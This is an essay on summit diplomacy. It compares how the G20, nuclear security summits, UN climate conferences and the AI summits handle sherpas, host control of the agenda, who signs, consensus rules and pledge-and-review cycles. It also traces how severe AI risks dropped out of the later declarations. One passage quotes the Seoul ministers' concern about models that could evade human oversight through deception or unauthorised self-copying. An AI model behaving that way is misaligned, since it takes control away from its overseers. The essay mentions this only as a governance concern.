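The most important preparatory decision for the Paris climate summit dates from 2013, when the parties meeting in Warsaw agreed that each country would decide its own contribution. Kyoto had set binding targets for industrialised countries only, and at Copenhagen in 2009 the parties were still arguing over who should do what. By the opening day in Paris, 186 of the 196 parties had submitted their targets, about twice as many as had made pledges at Copenhagen and Cancún. Letting countries set their own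 targets made agreement easier, partly because it asked less of them, since they are not legally bound to meet those targets. The United States and China had also announced their targets together in November 2014, which removed the biggest dispute of 2009.

The hosts handled the text differently too. The French built it from their consultations and circulated new drafts each morning, according to the Fridtjof Nansen Institute, a Norwegian research centre. They gave some of the drafting to delegations that had previously been obstructive. Brun writes that ministers reached consensus in several late-night sessions open only to country representatives, and thinks such sessions work because only the countries that care most turn up. The closed room was therefore only part of the problem in Copenhagen, where the leaders presented the other countries with a new document on the last night. In Paris,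 the small groups worked on the common text and reported back to everyone.

The French could also learn from Copenhagen and build on its 2°C goal and self-chosen targets. If leaders had opened the 2009 conference and then gone home, the negotiators would probably still have failed, and no leaders would have been there to salvage even an accord.

Leaders at the G20 and the nuclear summits have always arrived at the end, which usually works because their sherpas have nearly finished the text by then. Copenhagen showed that leaders should not be given an unfinished text, and that lesson is more useful for the AI summits than a rule about who speaks first. Two days is too short for leaders to open a negotiation and others to finish it.

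### Do the contacts outlast the summits?

Supporters of summits often claim that the relationships survive after the meetings stop. Rohlfing calls the networks that officials built at the nuclear summits an invaluable resource, but she gives no examples of anyone using them later. The available evidence comes from a handful of careers and is mixed.

Some former sherpas continue to work in diplomacy. Black brought his G7 and G20 experience to Bletchley, and Étienne became an ambassador. Several former G20 sherpas sat on the panel that advised South Africa's review. At the last nuclear security summit, 39 countries agreed that their officials would keep meeting in a contact group.

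Holgate's own career is a good test of whether personal contacts are enough, because she twice served as American ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, including the IAEA, which took over much of the summits' work. She writes that the diplomats at the IAEA have not reflected the consensus their leaders reached, and that delegations at its 2024 ministerial conference could not agree on a final statement. She blames wider political tensions for part of this. Another reason seems to be that her counterparts had mattered because of the leaders behind them, and by then those leaders had moved on.

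This supports the main objection to relying on sherpas, that a network tied to leaders' offices falls apart when the leaders change. The G20 is an example. Trump boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, in part because he dislikes multilateral institutions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025), his secretary of state, Rubio, then accused the South African hosts of ignoring American objections to joint texts and exposing the identities of American negotiators. This is only the American account, but a sherpa network can't work well if its members believe such things of one another. The United States excluded South Africa and cut the number of working groups to four. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, advised other members to find a permanent home for the joint health and finance task force, which the G20 had set up during the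 pandemic.

A change of leader doesn't always do this much damage. Carter replaced Ford in January 1977, and his sherpa had the outline of the Bonn bargain fifteen months later. A country can also leave a network without changing leader. Putin was president when Russia took part in the Hague nuclear summit in March 2014, and still president that autumn when Russia pulled out of preparations for the final summit. Relations with Washington were breaking down over Ukraine, and the sherpas had not yet met. The leader's interest in the forum appears to matter more than time in office.

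Networks based in ministries may be more durable. The G20's finance track existed for nine years before the first leaders' summit, and it has kept going under Trump. His Treasury secretary announced a full programme for 2026, including a ministers' meeting in North Carolina (US Treasury Department's *Secretary Bessent Announces 2026 G20 Finance Track Agenda* (2026)). But finance ministries have a narrower subject and reasons to talk whether or not their leaders meet, so the track's survival doesn't prove that AI officials could sustain a similar network.

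Governments could get some continuity between sherpas by giving the job to a senior civil servant, as Canada and Japan did, so that the next sherpa inherits the files and contacts. But a civil servant would have a weaker link to the leader, and sherpas were useful because they were close to the leader.

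## How the host country changes the agenda

The host usually decides what a summit's communiqué will be about, though sherpas can settle the wording. In a series without a treaty or a secretariat, a new host can change the subject just by planning a different kind of summit. Agenda drift occurs when priorities change from one host to the next without a joint decision by the participants.

Some agenda changes are deliberate. The nuclear security summits initially focused on material for bombs, but the leaders' first communiqué also encouraged states to secure other radioactive substances. When South Korea gave these more attention in 2012, it was following up on something the participants had already accepted. Agendas can also change because participants learn more. In 2015 the climate parties asked the UN's scientific panel to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The panel published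 its report in 2018, and at Glasgow in 2021 the parties put more weight on the 1.5°C limit.

Drift can be hard to tell apart from these cases because participants usually sign whatever text the host ends up with. A government that signs has accepted the new priorities but may have had no part in choosing them. The best evidence is often what happened to the old subject. If the participants agreed to drop it, or learned something that made it less important, there should be a decision or a reason on record, which is usually missing in cases of drift.

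### What a host controls

*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why governments give the chair of a negotiation special powers. With many parties and proposals, an agenda becomes too crowded to negotiate. Governments also hide what they would accept, so they can miss a deal that all of them would prefer to no deal. The chair keeps the agenda manageable, hears in private what each government could accept, and writes a single text for everyone to work on.

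The chair can also use these powers to help its own country. In Tallberg's theory, the chair first helps the parties find the range of deals that everyone would accept, then steers them to the one it prefers. Suppose every participant in an AI summit would sign any text that gave between a tenth and a half of its space to severe risks. A host that cares most about development can get a text that gives severe risks a tenth of the space, while a host that cares most about safety can get one that gives them half.

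Tallberg expects governments to tolerate the host's influence over the agenda when the chair rotates, because each of them will get a turn. The main danger of rotation is therefore discontinuity. The argument about taking turns fits the G20, where almost every member eventually hosts. It fits the AI summits less well, since most of the 89 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration will never host one. They may accept the host's choices because signing requires so little of them.

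The evidence for the theory comes mainly from the European Union. Tallberg (2009) reports firm support for it in EU negotiations, but asks whether the EU is a special case. He also describes a rival view, that chairs want to be seen as impartial and so hold back. An AI summit host has no permanent secretariat and few rules to follow, so it probably has more freedom to set the agenda than an EU presidency.

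A host can change the agenda through the title, the programme, the first draft, the guest list and its money. Governments use the title to work out what to prepare for. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he recalled as the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. The programme determines which subjects get months of preparation and which get a panel discussion.

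The first draft may matter most, because everyone else has to argue for changes to it. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the New Delhi declaration, officials at the Council of the EU sent national delegations a revised draft that already had India's seven headings. Apart from the list of endorsers, the final text differs from that draft only in spelling, punctuation and minor grammar corrections. Other governments may have won changes earlier, since this was a revised draft.

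The host's guest list affects who is there to object, and its money affects which projects have staff. Funding can also keep a topic on the agenda when the host changes. Since Bletchley, Britain has provided the secretariat for the international scientific report on AI safety, which has kept severe risks in front of later summits whatever their hosts preferred.

### From safety to impact

Britain had its own reasons for starting the AI series with safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that the country lacked America's influence over AI companies, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. It had strong researchers and the AI company DeepMind, so it could plausibly bring others together. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London as early as 2018, with ethics in mind. The committee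 considered the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligence, but the summit Britain eventually held gave priority to the dangers the committee had played down.

The first agenda was also one host's choice, so later hosts weren't departing from a neutral starting point. Still, the other participants adopted it. In the declaration published by the UK government, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They also resolved to keep working on these risks, including at "future international AI Safety Summits", a title no later host has used.

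South Korea, with Britain as co-chair, added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in 2024. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own chapter in their statement (published by the Australian government). Severe risks now shared the agenda, but the ministers described them more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They named models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could "evade human oversight" through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They also hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in France.

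The Seoul summit is best described as widening the agenda by agreement. Ministers kept the original subject and added to it, and the Bletchley declaration already had passages on development and the digital divide.

The title "AI Action Summit" had appeared in the Seoul declaration nearly nine months before the Paris summit, but the six priorities in the Paris statement are mostly about access, innovation, jobs, sustainability and cooperation. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives describing the AI that the signatories want. They commend the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but the only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". They left out the threshold proposals without reporting results or explaining why they had stopped, which is the clearest sign of drift in the series.

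India's preparations show that a subject can lose prominence within a single host's term. In a background note for the summit, IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, listed "Safe and Trusted AI" among seven themes. In the declaration, as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, this became "Secure and Trusted AI", and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. At Bletchley, the participants called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. The New Delhi declaration has a weaker version of this sentence, in which deepening the participants' understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

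| Summit | Title | Severe risks from advanced models | Earlier summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None to mention |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "severe risks", with examples (ministers) | Leaders build on Bletchley |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | Not mentioned | Signatories commend both |
| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

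Subjects other than severe risks also lost attention. In Paris, the participants launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. The New Delhi declaration mentions none of these. It introduces nine voluntary initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of tools for trusted AI and a playbook on workforce training. If every host starts its own projects and ignores the previous host's, few of them will last long enough to have much effect.

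The hosts were not the only cause of the shift. After January 2025, the Trump administration would probably have resisted a strong text on safety whoever the host was. But France had chosen its summit's title before the US election, so the change of administration can't explain how the shift began. The new administration probably did make it harder for India to reverse the shift.

### Was the shift justified?

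A summit about the dangers of frontier models gives many governments little to do because they have no frontier developer to regulate. In a speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres warned more broadly against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". IndiaAI applied this concern to safety, fearing that effective oversight would become a privilege of technologically advanced regions because tools for auditing models and testing them before release are scarce in developing countries. This is a serious argument, since a government that cannot test a model will get little use out of a promise about testing.

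Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits and defends the shift in a podcast interview, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026). Many visitors to New Delhi talked about crop yields, public services and jobs. He thinks this did not dilute the safety agenda and was necessary to build one that the rest of the world could join. But he also thinks people still don't take some risks seriously enough, particularly the loss of control over AI systems.

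One objection to the shift is that summits now try to cover too much. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House during the New Delhi summit, argued that the event had too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement. It noted that safety and security "once defined the agenda" but now competed with promises to spread AI faster. It recommended that experts and regional groups work out solutions in smaller meetings before bringing them to the large ones.

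Chatham House also noted that scientists had recently reported growing real-world evidence of severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The participants stopped mentioning severe risks in their declarations while this evidence was growing, so it is hard to describe the shift as learning.

The arguments for the shift are good reasons to add development and access to the agenda, but not to remove severe risks. A declaration with seven headings had room for a paragraph on those risks. It was more likely left out because it would have put off some signatories, perhaps including the United States, which refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi. The UN and the development banks already work on access to technology, but few other meetings bring American and Chinese officials together with the leading developers to discuss frontier risks. The change in agenda was therefore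 probably a net loss.

### The American G20

The United States has narrowed the G20 agenda this year, after earlier hosts added health, food security, climate and digital policy. According to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*, it organised its presidency around four working groups, on regulation, energy, technology and trade, and promised to return the G20 to its "core mission" of economic growth. This is a reasonable aim. Members were complaining about the number of groups, and if the earlier additions strayed from that mission, the United States could claim to be correcting the problem.

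Two anonymous delegates cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) said the United States pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender from the draft declaration at the second sherpa meeting, held in Washington at the end of June. They said it wanted to focus instead on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". The US government did not immediately comment. If the delegates are right, the new agenda is only partly a return to the old one, because immigration was not part of the leaders' response to the 2008 financial crisis.

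As host, the United States could take subjects off the agenda, but it couldn't make the other members accept its position on those that remained. Energy ministers meeting in Houston agreed on four texts, covering household energy access, faster approval of infrastructure, water and critical minerals. Another meeting produced principles for emerging technologies. But trade ministers could not agree on a statement about forced labour, and an American-backed proposal on excess industrial capacity also failed. China objected to several paragraphs of the finance ministers' text, including those on global imbalances, so the Americans issued it as a chair's statement. The Lowy Institute concludes that fewer priorities do not necessarily produce more consensus.

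The host has the most freedom over invitations. By 30 October the American list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December left out South Africa, a full member, and added Poland, according to *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (The Rio Times, 2026). *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that the United States had not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had attended every summit since she took office in 2019. An IMF spokesperson confirmed that she would not attend, while the World Bank said it had not yet received an invitation. The UN is also missing from the list, according to *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026).

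These organisations supply much of the data that G20 leaders use and carry out some of what they agree, but they attended only by custom, so the United States broke no rule by leaving them out. A commentator for the Chinese news site Ifeng warned that if one host can change such a custom alone, the G20 may swing with the politics of each new host. Britain, the next host, has privately indicated that it will invite both the IMF and the World Bank to its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Reuters report. That would restore the custom, but it would also support the commentator's warning, because the change would again come with a new host.

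### Climate presidencies

Climate conference hosts have most of the same tools, and several recent hosts have had an obvious interest in protecting fossil fuels. The United Arab Emirates chose Sultan Al Jaber, the head of its national oil company, as president of the 2023 conference in Dubai. The parties there agreed for the first time to call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", although many campaigners had expected Al Jaber to shield the industry.

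The Paris Agreement partly explains this result. It required the parties to complete their first review of collective progress in 2023, so any honest discussion had to address fossil fuels, the main source of emissions. Al Jaber's background may even have helped. Ignoring fossil fuels would have confirmed his critics' claims, and other oil producers had reason to trust him.

Azerbaijan, the next host, also depends on oil and gas, which its president called a "gift of God" at the summit's opening. The summit's main task was to set a new goal for climate finance. The parties, not the host, had put this on the agenda by deciding in 2015 to set a new goal before 2025. They settled on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead, but did not agree on how to follow up the Dubai promise on fossil fuels.

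India also complained that the conference president had declared the finance goal adopted before India's delegate, who had asked to speak, could object. Tallberg calls this kind of power control over procedure. The chair decides who speaks and when a decision has been reached, so a delegate who gets the floor even a few seconds after adoption may be able to complain about the decision but not block it.

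Brazil used its presidency to push beyond what the parties would accept. At Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but oil producers and others opposed it, and the final decision left it out. The conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, then announced that the Brazilian presidency would itself write two roadmaps, one on fossil fuels and one on stopping deforestation. This kept both subjects under discussion for another year. But no other government had promised to follow either roadmap, and the work depended on a presidency that would end when the next conference opened.

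Australia and Turkey divided the leadership of the 2026 climate conference. Both had wanted to host it, and neither would withdraw until a late compromise at Belém. Turkey got the formal presidency and the conference, in Antalya. Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister, got control of the negotiations, including the power to prepare draft texts. A meeting in the Pacific before the conference drew attention to the islands that Australia had wanted to help by hosting.

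The compromise split the host's powers between one country that had the venue, the guests and the money and another that wrote the drafts. This could restrain a host that wanted to bend the agenda, but it could also leave nobody with enough authority to broker a deal. It is unclear which happened when the "Antalya pact" collapsed, because the parties fell out over references to fossil fuels, as they had the year before under a single presidency.

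### What has held hosts back

The agenda of the nuclear security summits drifted least, probably mainly because the United States, which founded the series, stayed involved throughout. It hosted the first and last summits, and Holgate worked on the American preparations for all four. South Korea and the Netherlands could add subjects, but they worked alongside officials who remembered the series' original purpose. At The Hague, the three countries that had hosted summits jointly led the most demanding gift basket. Obama's four-year deadline for securing vulnerable material would also have been awkward to drop halfway.

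This continuity had drawbacks. When Russia withdrew from preparations for the final summit, it objected to a limited group of states drafting plans for international bodies such as the IAEA. An arrangement that depends on one president's interest is also unlikely to outlast that president. Britain has not played the same part in the AI series. Rishi Sunak, who convened the Bletchley summit, lost office in July 2024, and his successor's government refused to sign the Paris statement.

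Overlap between hosts has done much less to keep the agenda steady. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit and India co-chaired the Paris one, yet the agenda still drifted. The G20 has an established troika, but the Lowy Institute points out that the United States dispensed with it by excluding the previous host. After Dubai, the climate conferences formed a troika of the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Brazil to keep attention on the 1.5°C limit, but the fossil fuel promise still stalled in Azerbaijan. The other two members of a troika can give the new host advice and contacts but cannot overrule it, which is a problem for anyone proposing a troika for the AI summits.

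Standing work programmes are harder for a host to ignore. Officials in the G20's finance track are still working on long-standing subjects such as global imbalances, sovereign debt and financial regulation, while the sherpa track lost most of its subjects within a year. This difference may also be because the Trump administration cares more about finance than about the subjects it cut.

The strongest limit on the host's control of the agenda has been a treaty mandate to address a subject by a set date. Without one, a country that disagrees with the host can usually get a sentence removed under consensus rules, but it can add a missing subject only if everyone else, including the host, agrees. At the Dubai and Baku climate summits, the hosts could not leave out the mandated subjects because earlier decisions by the parties had already put them on the agenda. A mandate cannot determine the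 outcome, as the weak follow-up on fossil fuels shows, but it does require the parties to address the subject.

In Seoul, the AI ministers gave themselves something like a mandate by planning to have their threshold proposals ready before the next summit. The mandate failed because no treaty or rule of procedure obliged France, the next host, to put the proposals on the programme.

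## Who is invited, and who has to agree

In a series without a treaty, the host also decides how many governments take part and whether all of them must accept the text. These are separate choices, though people often treat them as one question about how inclusive a summit should be. A summit of twenty governments can fail because one refuses to sign, and a summit of a hundred can publish a statement that only sixty support.

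| | Every participant must accept the text | Each participant decides whether to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Limited guest list | G20 communiqués | Gift baskets at the nuclear security summits |
| Open to nearly every state | Decisions of the UN climate conferences | New Delhi AI declaration |

A G20 host can shorten the guest list, as the United States did this year by excluding South Africa. But any member that attends can block a joint text, so when China objected this year, the finance meeting produced a chair's statement instead of a communiqué. The climate conferences apply the same consensus rule to 198 parties. The nuclear security summits avoided this problem with gift baskets, which let willing states go ahead without the others. India did something similar on a larger scale by publishing the New Delhi declaration with a list of endorsers, which kept growing after the AI summit.

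The AI summits have no fixed rule on who has to agree. Every country represented at Bletchley Park accepted the declaration there, but France published the Paris statement without the agreement of the United States and Britain.

### Why breadth may cost depth

Suppose five countries with equal emissions are willing to cut them by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If all five must accept the same cut, they can agree on only 10%, because the least willing country would reject anything more. If the three most willing go ahead alone, they can agree on 30%, which lowers the combined emissions of all five by 18%. The two most willing could agree on 40%, but that would lower the total by only 16%, so a group can also be too small.

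Gilligan's (2004) *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* showed that the trade-off in this argument follows from its assumption that every country has to do the same thing. In his model, countries can set their policies at different levels, and for a broad class of problems, adding members does not make cooperation shallower. If each of the five countries promised the most it would accept, emissions would fall by 30% with no country left out.

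Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, found that specific obligations reduced the number of countries joining a treaty, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance raised participation substantially. A summit host that wants more signatures may therefore have to accept vaguer promises or fund assistance, but doesn't necessarily have to give up monitoring.

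For AI, whether governments can make different commitments depends largely on what they are promising. They could easily do different amounts of testing, based on how many developers they have. They can't so easily set different thresholds for severe risk, because a developer could release its model from the country with the loosest one. A communiqué is the most uniform kind of commitment, since everyone signs the same text.

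### Starting with the willing

Climate diplomats long assumed that nobody would cut emissions unless everyone accepted the same commitments. Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?* rejects this assumption and argues for local experiments that others can copy. The simplest alternative is to start with a small group and add members.

The nuclear security summits had some success in adding countries to an agreement after it was made. Malin and Roth (2016) report in *A New Era for Nuclear Security* that Jordan, China and India later joined the 2014 statement on carrying out the IAEA's security recommendations, although China and India had not been open to such initiatives before. Research on trade suggests something similar. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups struggle to make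 deep agreements at first because their members want different things, but that this trade-off between size and depth disappears in follow-up agreements.

Some clubs form partly in response to the countries outside them, which makes them unlikely to expand. In November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains amid competition with China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). China is unlikely to join, and an AI safety club with the same members would have trouble convincing Beijing that it had a different purpose.

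In *Catalytic Cooperation*, Hale (2020) questions whether free riding, meaning benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing, is the main obstacle to cooperation. He argues that on some problems countries hold back because they have no reason to start. This is likely when acting brings a country some benefit of its own, countries differ in how much they want to act, and action becomes more worthwhile as more countries join in.

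A few governments, for example, subsidised solar power early, manufacturers expanded, and panels became so cheap that even countries with no interest in leading on climate installed them. In such cases, a summit needs to get the first countries to act and give the others regular chances to join. Hale's main example is the Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own targets and update them regularly.

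Melnick, who studies climate policy, found that countries tend to do more when others do more, whereas free riders would do less. This fits Hale's theory, but cheaper technology could also have led many governments to act at about the same time without influencing one another.

Testing AI models meets Hale's conditions fairly well. A government that tests them learns about threats to its own country, and other governments can reuse its methods. Withholding a dangerous model doesn't meet them, because a developer that holds back leaves more of the market to those that don't. Catalytic cooperation could probably spread testing, but it is much less likely to spread restraint.

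### Signatures on the AI declarations

Secondary sources differ on how many governments accepted each AI declaration. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories for the Paris statement, but the official list has 60. Ritchie and colleagues count 27 countries at Bletchley Park, perhaps leaving out the host, while the declaration lists 28.

The New Delhi figures differ mainly because countries kept joining. The total was 88 on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's IT minister broke this down as 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration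 on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, including the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

The table uses only the official lists.

| Text | Countries | Organisations | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28, later 29 | EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | EU | No | Yes | Yes |
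| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | EU, IFAD | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nineteen countries, including Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea, accepted the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts and the Seoul ministers' statement, as did the EU. Neither the United States nor China, where companies build most of the frontier models, accepted all four, and only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have the support of both.

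The American and British refusals at Paris drew most of the attention, but four other Bletchley countries (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey) are also missing from the Paris list. According to HCAMag, a British government spokesperson complained that the Paris statement had too little practical content on global governance. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, although it has even less on that subject. The stated reason therefore can't fully explain Britain's refusal at Paris, and the American decision to sign at New Delhi may have made it easier for Britain to sign.

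The declarations only loosely fit the trade-off between breadth and depth. The vaguest text has the most endorsers, and the most precise description of severe risks is in the Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not sign. But the ten leaders at Seoul, the smallest group, signed a more general text than the 27 ministers did. The leaders' annex included a plan for publicly backed AI safety institutes to work together, which requires staff and money. China had also accepted the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm, so its presence did not rule out strong language on risk.

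The New Delhi summit drew a wider group of signatories but produced very few promises that anyone could check. The signatories only "take note" of seven of the nine initiatives, as the climate parties did with the Copenhagen Accord, and "recognize" the other two.

It did produce a text that rivals endorsed, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. More than 30 of the endorsing countries had not signed any of the earlier texts. These governments now have some standing to ask what happens next, and a few may host later summits. That has some value, but the AI summits gain less from adding signatures than they did in 2023, because the UN now offers a forum open to every member state. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to hold its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and its second in New York in May 2027, according to ANI's *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

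### Russia's absence in 2016

The number of signatures is especially misleading when a few states hold most of the dangerous material. The United States and Russia have roughly 80% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, according to Malin and Roth, and Russia did not attend the last nuclear security summit. It had left the preparations in 2014, complaining about who got to write the plans, as its relations with Washington were collapsing over Ukraine.

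If the least willing member sets the level, Russia's departure should have let the others go further, and to some extent they did. China and India accepted the statement on implementation, and all but three participants (Gabon, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) joined at least one of 18 gift baskets and nine joint statements. But the participants still did not agree on a minimum global standard for nuclear security. They also adopted action plans for the IAEA, the UN, Interpol and two other groupings, but Malin and Roth thought the plans did little to strengthen these bodies.

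Russia's absence probably gave the other participants less additional freedom than the theory predicts, because Russia had only ever been able to block the communiqué, not the gift baskets. Other participants had their own reasons to keep the communiqué weak.

The drawback of Russia's boycott was more obvious. The action plans needed Russian cooperation in every organisation they covered, including the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership of more than 80 states that Russia and the United States chaired jointly. A separate US–Russian working group on nuclear energy and security had already stopped meeting in 2014. Russian attendance at the summit might not have revived it, since Russia attended the 2014 summit in The Hague and still refused to sign the implementation statement. The boycott was at least as much a result of the breakdown in cooperation as a cause of it.

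Malin and Roth suggested a way to combine broad membership with a small group that can act. At the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, states set up a contact group that any IAEA member could join. Malin and Roth worried that the group's size and variety would make its discussions shallow, and proposed an executive committee of former summit hosts, plus Russia if it was willing. Such a committee would decide only the agenda, so states outside it would give up relatively little.

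Agreements on frontier AI have the same weakness when either the United States or China stays out. China did not endorse the Seoul texts and the United States did not endorse the Paris statement, so each lacked one of the two most important countries. If a text placed real limits on developers, even ninety other endorsements would not make up for that absence.

### Consensus at the climate conferences

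The parties to the UN climate convention have never adopted a voting rule. They could not agree on one at their first conference in 1995, so they have applied the rest of their draft rules of procedure and decided substantive matters by consensus. In practice, the president of the conference declares a decision adopted if no party formally objects.

This gives the president some discretion, and it matters who objects. In 2009, objections from five countries stopped the parties from adopting the Copenhagen Accord. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference adopted the main agreements over Bolivia's protest, reasoning that one country could not have a veto. At Doha in 2012, the Qatari president similarly adopted decisions over Russia's objection. Russia responded the next June by holding up the agenda of one of the negotiating bodies, which lost almost two weeks of work.

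More often a few states weaken a text without blocking it. In the closing session at Glasgow in 2021, India, with China's support, asked to change "phase out" to "phase down" in a promise on coal power without emissions capture. Many delegations objected, but they accepted the change to save the rest of the decision. At Belém in 2025, a fossil fuel roadmap was dropped from the text even though more than 80 countries supported it.

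The least willing member sets the level of ambition only as long as the others prefer a weak text to none. When the "Antalya pact" collapsed, the more ambitious countries had rejected a text as too weak. Countries that refuse a weak text also lose whatever else was in the package.

Consensus has some advantages. When the parties at Dubai called for a transition away from fossil fuels, nobody could dismiss the call as the demand of a majority, because the oil producers had accepted the wording. A vote would have produced stronger wording sooner, but it could not have made the losing side close its coal plants. Sabel and Victor, in a brief for the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, give much of the credit for the Paris Agreement to its flexible system, which did not require countries to accept one central set of commitments. This is close to Gilligan's point, since the parties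 needed consensus on the framework but not on each country's target.

The consensus rule causes the most trouble when the parties need a common answer to a question, such as whether to mention fossil fuels. The same problem can affect a body with a permanent staff. In 2024, the IAEA's ministerial conference on nuclear security ended without a joint declaration. In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed letting the climate parties vote as a last resort. The proposal failed, partly because the countries that benefit from the consensus rule can use it to block changes to it.

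## Reporting, review and deadlines

Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target and can choose an easy one. The agreement therefore depends heavily on a process that negotiators call pledge and review, in which governments report on their targets and are compared with one another at fixed intervals.

"Review" can refer to several different arrangements. Suppose some governments promise to test the most capable AI models before developers release them. With self-reporting, each government publishes its own account of what it tested. This gives others a public claim to check, but a government that tested two minor models and skipped the important one can report only the two. With a common template, every government answers the same questions, including how many models developers released on its territory, so the same government would have to report that it tested two of three.

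Neither arrangement shows whether the tests were any good. In a peer review, experts from other governments read the answers, ask questions and perhaps visit. They can offer advice, but they usually see only what the host shows them, and they may go easy on a country that will review their own next year. In independent verification, someone with their own access, such as an inspector or auditor, checks the facts without relying on the government's word. This is the only arrangement that would reliably catch a false report, and governments rarely agree to it.

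Setting a date for the next round gives officials a deadline and other governments a fixed occasion to ask what happened to the last promise, though it adds no information. The Paris Agreement combines a set date for the next round with self-reporting, a template and peer review, but it has no independent verification.

### The Paris cycle, step by step

1. **Pledge.** Every five years each party submits a national climate plan, officially a "nationally determined contribution", 9 to 12 months before that year's conference. The plans due in 2025 contain targets for 2035. Each is supposed to go further than the one before.
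2. **Report.** Every two years each party submits a transparency report on its emissions and its progress towards its target, using common tables. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. The poorest countries and small island states may report when they are able to.
3. **Review.** A team of experts from other countries checks the report against the rules, and other parties can then question the government in an open session. The experts may not judge whether the target itself is adequate.
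4. **Stocktake.** Every five years the parties assess their collective progress. The first global stocktake ended at Dubai in 2023 and the next is due in 2028. It doesn't rate individual countries.

The results of the stocktake should then inform the next pledges. No one officially tells a government that its target is too low, because the experts who review individual countries do not assess their ambition and the stocktake assesses only collective ambition. Governments designed it this way because many would not have joined otherwise. A committee handles missing reports and plans, but its rules forbid it to punish anyone.

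The pledges also lack a common format. Some governments promise an absolute cut in emissions and others a cut per unit of economic output, so adding the pledges up takes a good deal of modelling. The parties tried again at Antalya in November 2026 to agree on what a pledge should contain, but Chatterjee and Kung report that they failed. The item passed to the next session.

### The 2025 round

Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, found that only 13 of the 195 parties submitted their pledges by the deadline of 10 February 2025, and that those that missed it produced 83% of global emissions. Most of the late parties submitted their pledges later.

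| Date | Parties with new pledges |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 |
| End of September 2025 | 64, some only announced |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| August 2026 | 154 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The November 2025 figure comes from the UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers*, and the latest figure comes from its *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the parties never adopted. More than two dozen parties had still submitted nothing 21 months after the deadline.

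The biggest jump in submissions came in the six weeks before the Belém conference opened on 10 November 2025. The official deadline had little force because nothing happened on that day. Officials seem to have worked toward the date when their ministers would meet those of other countries, much as Mexico and Ukraine finished removing their uranium in the month of the Seoul summit. This is fairly good evidence that a scheduled meeting gets governments to deliver a document, but it isn't evidence of the document's quality.

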